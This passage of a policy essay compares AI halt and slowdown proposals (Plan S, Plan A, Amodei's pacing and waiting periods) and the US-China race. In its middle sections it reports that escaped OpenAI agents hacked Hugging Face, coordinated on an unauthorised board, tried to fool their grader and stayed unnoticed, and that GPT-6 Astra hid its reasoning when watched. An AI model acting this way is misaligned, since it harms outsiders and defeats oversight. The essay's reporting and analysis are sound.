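| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

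The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers had already done by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the international body that runs the agreement could exempt safe applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At a realistic speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore train small models but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

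That protection weakens if algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, a training run that now takes two years on sixteen chips would take about nine days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, although its authors say restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban extends to teaching and publishing such work.

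### Inspectors and cheats

The United States and China would make up the agreement's Executive Council at first, and a technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. Every training run in the middle band would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

Governments would have 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and bring them under monitoring. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. New chips are easy to track from the factory because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes some of the machines needed to produce them.

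Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Slow cables between chips would make large-scale training impractical but still let finished models run, because running a model needs much less communication between chips than training one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a more precise check. Devices on the network record the data passing between chips, and the operator commits to those records so that nobody can change them later. Inspectors then examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection.

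A secret project could be discovered even if it evaded the chip inspectors. The leading AI companies together have only about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared from public work. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Both powers would keep spying on each other, and either could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours.

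This last provision has a serious gap. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so either founding power could veto an inspection of its own sites. The council must also be unanimous when it decides whether anyone has broken the agreement. The draft works well against a third country, but if Washington and Beijing suspected each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services and their own willingness to act on the findings.

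Under the draft agreement, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. The other parties can then impose sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort any party may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. The attacker must publish its reasons, may not annex territory and must stop once the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate, though a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after an air strike on its data centres. A country may withdraw with a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it starts building superintelligence.

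Parts of the draft may already be out of date. In August 2025 its authors judged that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on training and let people use those models freely. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor how models were used, which is harder and more intrusive. Less than a year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so a halt that began now would probably need that monitoring too.

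### Plan A: pause, then go on in the open

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own plan, Plan A, as a story called *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China prevent a superintelligence that would have arrived in 2030 and build one safely in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year (*First look*, 2026).

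The story begins much like Plan S. Both countries declare their computing power, suspend all new training runs and negotiate. Inspectors from each side then watch the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's account of a plan he helped to write, reports an estimate that the two sides could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring equipment would be ready in one to two years. Kokotajlo thinks the equipment would add at most about 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

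Unlike Plan S, Plan A lets training resume in the early 2030s. Companies must publish their algorithms and let others inspect their research, but they keep their model weights private so that terrorists and secret projects cannot copy them. The two governments jointly set and raise a ceiling on capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when AI matches the best human experts, keep that AI in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment.

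China and America each build their new data centres within the other's reach, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, to discourage either side from leaving the deal. If the deal collapses, each country destroys its own machines before its rival can take them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making data centres vulnerable does not necessarily make a deal stable. In a crisis, each side might be tempted to move first.

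The choice between the plans depends mainly on how long a deal would last and whether stronger AI would help with alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises the concern that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within about a decade and set off another race. In that case, the time would be better spent making progress under supervision. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that systems clever enough to solve alignment may also be clever enough to cause disaster.

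Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He accepts the comparison to Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six risk, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%.

### Whose consent?

Häggström makes an argument from consent that does not depend on the exact size of the risk. A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent even for an operation that will probably help, and Häggström thinks something similar applies to a technology that might kill everyone. He accepts that waiting for every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which he calls a bit much, but he thinks the developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

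One objection to a halt is that people who are dying now have not consented to waiting. About 62 million people die each year, so some 1.2 billion would die during a halt of twenty years. Advanced AI would not have saved all of them, but many might have wanted to take the chance.

But their claim has limits. A dying patient may be entitled to try an experimental drug, but not to make everyone else take it, and nobody can launch a superintelligence that puts only volunteers at risk. Anyone who demands the gamble is therefore asking other people to risk lives they already have and want to keep.

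To enforce a halt, however, governments would have to take control of chips, punish researchers and perhaps bomb data centres to keep a possible cure from being developed. People whom that cure might have saved are surely owed a say in the decision. That is a reason to count their votes, as Häggström's proposal would, but it does not entitle a few companies to go ahead without asking anybody.

His majority rule is still much weaker than medical consent. If 60% of the world accepted the risk, the other 40% would have their lives put at risk against their will, and children would have no say. Consent also could not be well informed while experts disagree so widely about the danger. Such a vote would be more like an election, which may be the best available standard for a decision that affects everyone, but it does not satisfy the principle that nobody may gamble with another person's life.

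It would also be hard to find out what the majority wants. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of the world's population. A representative poll would be better, but asking people whether AI should slow down is a poor way to learn what risk of death they would accept in exchange for a much longer life. If asked about that trade directly, they might not favour a halt. If an informed majority chose the gamble, Häggström's condition would be met even though nobody had shown that the technology was safe.

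### Could a halt ever end?

Plan S has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions do not include a public vote. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but amendments need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues see this requirement as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules, but it also means that either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely, perhaps because it feared that the other would benefit more from lifting it.

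A ban on teaching and publishing could make the halt harder to end. After thirty years, most people who had trained a frontier model would have retired, and governments might see little reason to reopen a dangerous field that few voters remembered. Everyone alive today would then miss the benefits that Bostrom describes. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider this far better than extinction, but supporters of a halt should take the loss into account.

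The AI Futures Project is more worried that a halt would end too soon. Alexander mentions that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. A hidden project with the missing 1.5% of chips might reach a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train a model that now requires a giant data centre, and stopping that could take far more intrusive policing. These seem good reasons to think a halt is more likely to collapse than to become permanent. They also suggest that a halt of several decades, which MIRI thinks may be necessary, would be very hard to maintain.

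There is also no agreed test of "safe enough". *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that inspectors can count chips, but somebody must still judge whether the argument for a system's safety is sound. Nuclear regulators make such judgements using decades of operating records, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence. Even a long run of good behaviour could be misleading, given Kokotajlo's point about hidden faults.

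Plan S makes the test especially hard to pass because it stops training well before systems become dangerous. Researchers would have to show that their methods work on superintelligence while studying only much weaker models. Plan A lets them study stronger systems, but building those systems carries risk. Plan A would still allow the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

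## The case for slowing down without stopping

Plan A would stop training and later let it resume under supervision, while Dario Amodei would keep training going at a slower pace. In the second part of his essay, Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, so he objects to comparing AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the danger very small. He has long hoped, and still hopes, that a careful company near the front of the race could get its rivals to copy its precautions. Since September 2026, he has also argued that the whole industry is moving too fast for safety work to keep up.

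The term "pacing" comes from *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed in July. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. In September Amodei went further and said that the slowdown should begin.

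### What changed in 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind. One is that AI progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which largely supports him. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

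Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured speedup, so such estimates are a poor guide to the pace of research. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's analysis because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

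Still, if METR is right, safety researchers now have about half as long to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. Anthropic would have to halve its speed just to return to the pace of a year earlier.

Amodei's other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Escaped OpenAI agents hacked platforms including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. They also tried to fool the automated system that graded them, and some gave up their own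 chance of success to help the group. For two months nobody noticed what the agents were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable. He thinks such a swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has had similar but less serious incidents, so he does not regard this as one company's failure.

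The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own agents. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because at least one of the models was a pre-release version that refused fewer requests than usual, and OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of the two months. Amodei's forecast also assumes that capabilities will grow while alignment does not improve. That may be wrong, but it is a reasonable assumption for someone arguing that alignment needs more time.

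### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth a pause because they could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can examine the behaviour and test remedies. Amodei believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He would use the time for alignment, more thorough testing, more disciplined company operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

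In terms of Bostrom's model, Amodei is betting that safety research has become very productive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%. If research cuts it by 90% a year, one extra year brings it down to 2%. If research cuts it by only 10% a year, two extra years still leave it at about 16%, and Amodei's plan achieves little. The blogger thezvi, who follows the industry closely, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

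If Amodei's forecast is about right, models are now capable enough for researchers to learn something from them and still weak enough to study without much danger, but this period will be short. Someone could use the comparison with bacteria to argue that companies should wait until next year to slow down, because models will be more informative then. But next year's models may also be able to do the kind of damage Amodei fears.

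### Evaluators, democracies, China

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Without them, nobody outside could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step at once, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

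Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. But bank supervisors work for the government, as The New Indian Express points out in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, contracts with them and keeps a limited power to redact their findings. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which sees the plan as a way to shut out smaller competitors, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with a contract that large has a reason not to upset its client. thezvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

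Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, so Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver. He prefers regulation because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate, but legislation is slow, so he thinks voluntary standards should start in the meantime. Either route needs support from the US government, and President Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax".

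The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The monitoring devices in Plan A, which do not exist yet, might solve this problem from inside the data centre.

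The top level seems hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. thezvi takes him to mean a pause by America or by Anthropic alone, and wants him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first would not apply to such a pause, because they would stop too, but his concern about losing AI's benefits still would.

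### Five principles for a law

The second essay, dated 30 November, is mainly about legislation. In it, Amodei proposes five principles for companies at or near the frontier. The table follows the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What a law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. They disclose serious incidents. |
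| Testing and auditing | A government agency or a licensed outside body tests the models. Authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable. |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies give independent evaluators access close to that of employees. |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. |
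| Pacing | Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or authorities can block their training or deployment. |

The rules would cover what companies do with a model before its release, which matters because most of the speedup in research comes from unreleased models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed every rule would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

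Much would depend on who sets the thresholds. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest defining in advance when automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that line, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that this would do more good than harm, since governments may regulate badly.

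### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the most original of the five principles. When a company finishes training a model much more capable than its predecessors, it normally starts using the model at once to help develop the next one. Under Amodei's proposal, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Human researchers would use the time to study the new model before it influenced its successors.

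The wait matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a company needs four months to develop and train each model. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from four months to seven. If AI later cuts development time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle from one month to four. Even if development took no time, the company could complete only about four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day one. So the rule would slow today's research moderately and prevent a runaway acceleration later.

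METR lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If a 90-day rule had applied to the first, researchers could not have used it to improve later models until October, when the third was finished or nearly finished.

The effect would be smaller than in the simple calculation, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A company might also make many small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger the rule. And someone would have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. The version Anthropic is trying out would exempt safety research, but learning why a model fails at a task often helps researchers improve it at that task.

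### What the companies have done

OpenAI paused first, announcing on 18 August 2026 that it would stop some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, August 2026). The pause affected its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that the model was extremely good at hacking, and that OpenAI wanted to tighten security and run more safety tests. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. In mid-September the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while it added new safeguards, according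 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

OpenAI next paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Training then resumed with new restrictions, which OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This pause was shorter than the one in August, but the company could say what had gone wrong and what it had changed before restarting.

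Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, and says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei wants to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety-related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

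Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it. The company has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. In early December 2026, the hold on releases and the delay of pretraining were still in force.

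Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Amodei has not said who will check the 14 days. The company had also disclosed the delay in October, as a risk to investors, in the documents for its stock market listing. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is unlikely to be invented, but the disclosure does not show how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

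### Too little

Many people who share Amodei's fears think his measures are far too weak. He says himself that researchers need an extra year or two, and a six-week delay at one company would provide at most a small part of that. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under the proposed law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him along with Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody can reliably determine what a model might do. Companies could then continue as dangerously as before, with official approval. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until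 comprehensive federal rules exist.

Others doubt that Anthropic means what it says. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers point out that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

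The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. But the point about February is serious. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Now that the company has withdrawn its earlier commitments, that promise depends on the judgement of people who would lose a great deal by stopping.

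Anthropic's lobbying raises a similar doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he notes that the only federal bill the company has promoted, a draft from October, included little of what the essay describes. Under that draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei now promises to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing them into a strong bill to see whether Anthropic supports it.

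### Could companies simply slow down?

The investor David Sacks counters that the leading companies need no permission to slow down. They can stop at any time if they think they are moving too fast, he says, and the prospect of lawsuits already gives them a reason to keep their systems under control. The pauses of 2026 show that he is right on the first point, since Anthropic needed neither a law nor an antitrust waiver to postpone its training run.

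The argument about lawsuits is weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outsiders who had not chosen to do business with OpenAI, so customers could not have prevented the harm by going elsewhere. A court can make a company pay for such damage afterwards, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

One company slowing down alone might not delay progress much. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that removing any one developer would slow progress by less than 10%. Its researchers would probably move to competitors, and cloud providers would rent their computers to somebody else. Progress might even speed up if the talent and computing power ended up in one place. OpenAI allows for competition in its safety rules, where it has said since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if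 a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that if a careful company has an 80% chance of building superintelligence safely and its rivals have only 60%, the careful company makes things worse by dropping out of the race. This assumes that its presence does not make everyone else hurry. Amodei admits that a company at the front accelerates the field, and if that lowered everyone's chances by more than 20 percentage points, the world would be better off if the careful company dropped out.

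The comparison also concerns a company that drops out altogether, but a company can wait longer between models or move more researchers to safety work and still compete. It can also promise to slow down if all its rivals do. Alexander recommends this, and protesters have demanded it outside the companies' offices. Tech Trenches dismisses such promises, arguing that one rival will always refuse, so nobody will have to keep them. A law could bind the company that refuses, but Amodei's essay names no bill or sponsor for his speed limit.

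## The case for keeping the lead over rival states

The speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to pass would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump has refused to slow down for this reason. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says that a country can win the race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of doing either.

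### Four premises

The case for keeping the lead depends on four premises:

1. The first state with advanced AI gains a very large advantage over every other state.
2. The advantage lasts long enough for that state to make it permanent.
3. A rival would use the advantage much worse than one's own side would.
4. A delay would let that rival catch up and pull ahead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that people who want to race also assume that AGI is feasible soon and that the rival is trying to build it. The advantage these people have in mind is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

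If all the premises are true, a delay could be one of the worst decisions a democracy ever made. Tyrannies have often ended because their subjects rebelled or their enemies defeated them, but a state with a decisive advantage in AI might be safe from both. Even a modest chance of a tyranny that neither could end might justify taking considerable risks to prevent it.

A lead is also useful for safety. A country that is a year ahead can stop for several months when its systems become dangerous and still finish first. If it were level with its rival, it would fall behind unless both stopped. America might therefore do best to go fast now, keep advanced chips from China and use its lead to pause near the end. Bostrom also expects a late pause to improve safety more than an early one. But the plan works only if the leader stops, and a government that has spent years treating speed as a matter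 of national survival may not want to.

The third premise usually compares a democracy with a one-party state. People fear that an authoritarian winner would abolish free elections and control whole populations permanently. A state with contested elections and independent courts has more ways to stop a leader from misusing AI. But the comparison has to consider the government that will be in power when the technology arrives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a state's intentions can change because new people take office or because overwhelming power tempts the people already there. An American government might also treat its own citizens well and everyone else badly, since foreigners cannot vote it out.

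### From a lead to dominance

A small lead could grow if AI takes over AI research. Suppose America is six months ahead when this happens, and research then becomes ten times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, America will have made as much progress as five years of research at the old speed would have produced. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the speedup will fade and the gap will grow less.

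No one knows how large a lead in AI capability a state would need to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step would be enough. If AI improves in many small steps, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The leader could also win by growing richer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this route, which requires no aggression against anyone. Today, if two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so growth might speed up as the economy expanded. Forethought represents this with the equation

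Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Growth at any moment is then proportional to output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two blocs that exchange neither goods nor ideas, one with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. When the larger bloc has doubled its output, it has 67% of the total. When it has grown tenfold it has 86%, and when it has grown a hundredfold it has 98%.

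The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Forethought thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the others far behind, and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

Trade makes the result harder to reach. America produces about 25% of world output, and if the other 75% formed a single trading bloc, it would outgrow America. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (The 70% figure works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 25:75 to 200:75, since a 25% share cannot itself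 rise eightfold.) America and its allies together already have more than half.

But no country makes everything it needs. If America stopped trading, for example, it would have to reinvent the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would still leave America with the majority of world output. If output then doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover.

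The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that technology spreads. An American AI company would earn a lot by advising a German factory on how to build better robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so much of the new technology would be too. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. Members of such a bloc would have to worry that a majority might later hold back the other members in the same way.

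A country that got far ahead might be able to make its lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that claimed most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology.

Military dominance could come sooner, but a state seeking it would have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. AI might help it find enemy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically superior state can impose on others. According to Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani would still call dominance a gamble if AI made a first strike 95% effective. Against 600 warheads, such a strike would leave 30, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities.

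Nuclear weapons are less useful against economic domination, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's growth rate is hard to believe. So if the first premise is true, slow economic domination may be a more realistic danger than sudden conquest.

### How large the leads are

The table below begins with Amodei's estimates, which are the judgements of an executive with an interest in the debate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. It measures the gap between America and China as the number of months before a Chinese model reaches a similar score.

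Epoch also compares closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. This partly compares America with China, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models?* makes a similar comparison on 17 tests and finds a larger gap when the test questions are secret.

| Comparison | Gap | How measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies with one another | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei's judgement |
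| American and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei's judgement |
| American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI's index |
| Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI's index |
| Closed and open-weight models | 8 to 10 months | 8 tests with secret questions |
| Closed and open-weight models | 4 to 6 months | 9 public tests |

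Developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the results with secret questions are probably more accurate. Developers also choose which of their own test results to publish, so those results need the same caution. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. On those figures, China was about level with one leading American company and behind another. Public comparisons also leave out the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use, so the real gap may be wider.

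A seven-month lead is about five times as long as Anthropic's six-week postponement. But it is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety researchers need, so America would lose its lead by waiting that long unless China slowed down as well. An American slowdown would also slow China to some extent, as Kokotajlo points out, but probably not for two years. The fourth premise is therefore a weak argument against a short delay, but a strong one against a long delay that binds only America.

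### Why a lead might not last

Copying an AI advance is easier than discovering it. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better with more computing time. A competitor can also question a model through its public service and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a state with enough chips can start from one of those. China's strength in such models spreads its influence, as Leavy says, but it also makes it harder for any country, including China, to keep a monopoly.

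A rival state could quickly end a lead by stealing a model. Security experts rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and a company at the highest level could keep out the best-equipped foreign spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the companies at level two or three in 2025 and thought reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. This gives people who want to keep the lead a reason to slow down, since a company that trains a better model before it can protect it may lose that model to a rival.

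Secrets might become easier to keep later. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human will know the important details, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Stopping the AIs from leaking should be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country might then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But this assumes the AIs are loyal to their owners, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence against that. If the commenter is right, the second premise is doubtful today but could suddenly become true.

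### Why a rival might strike first

The more confident everyone is that the leader will soon dominate, the more reason the others have to stop it beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys part of what they are fighting over and there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its strength later, because no higher authority can hold it to the promise.

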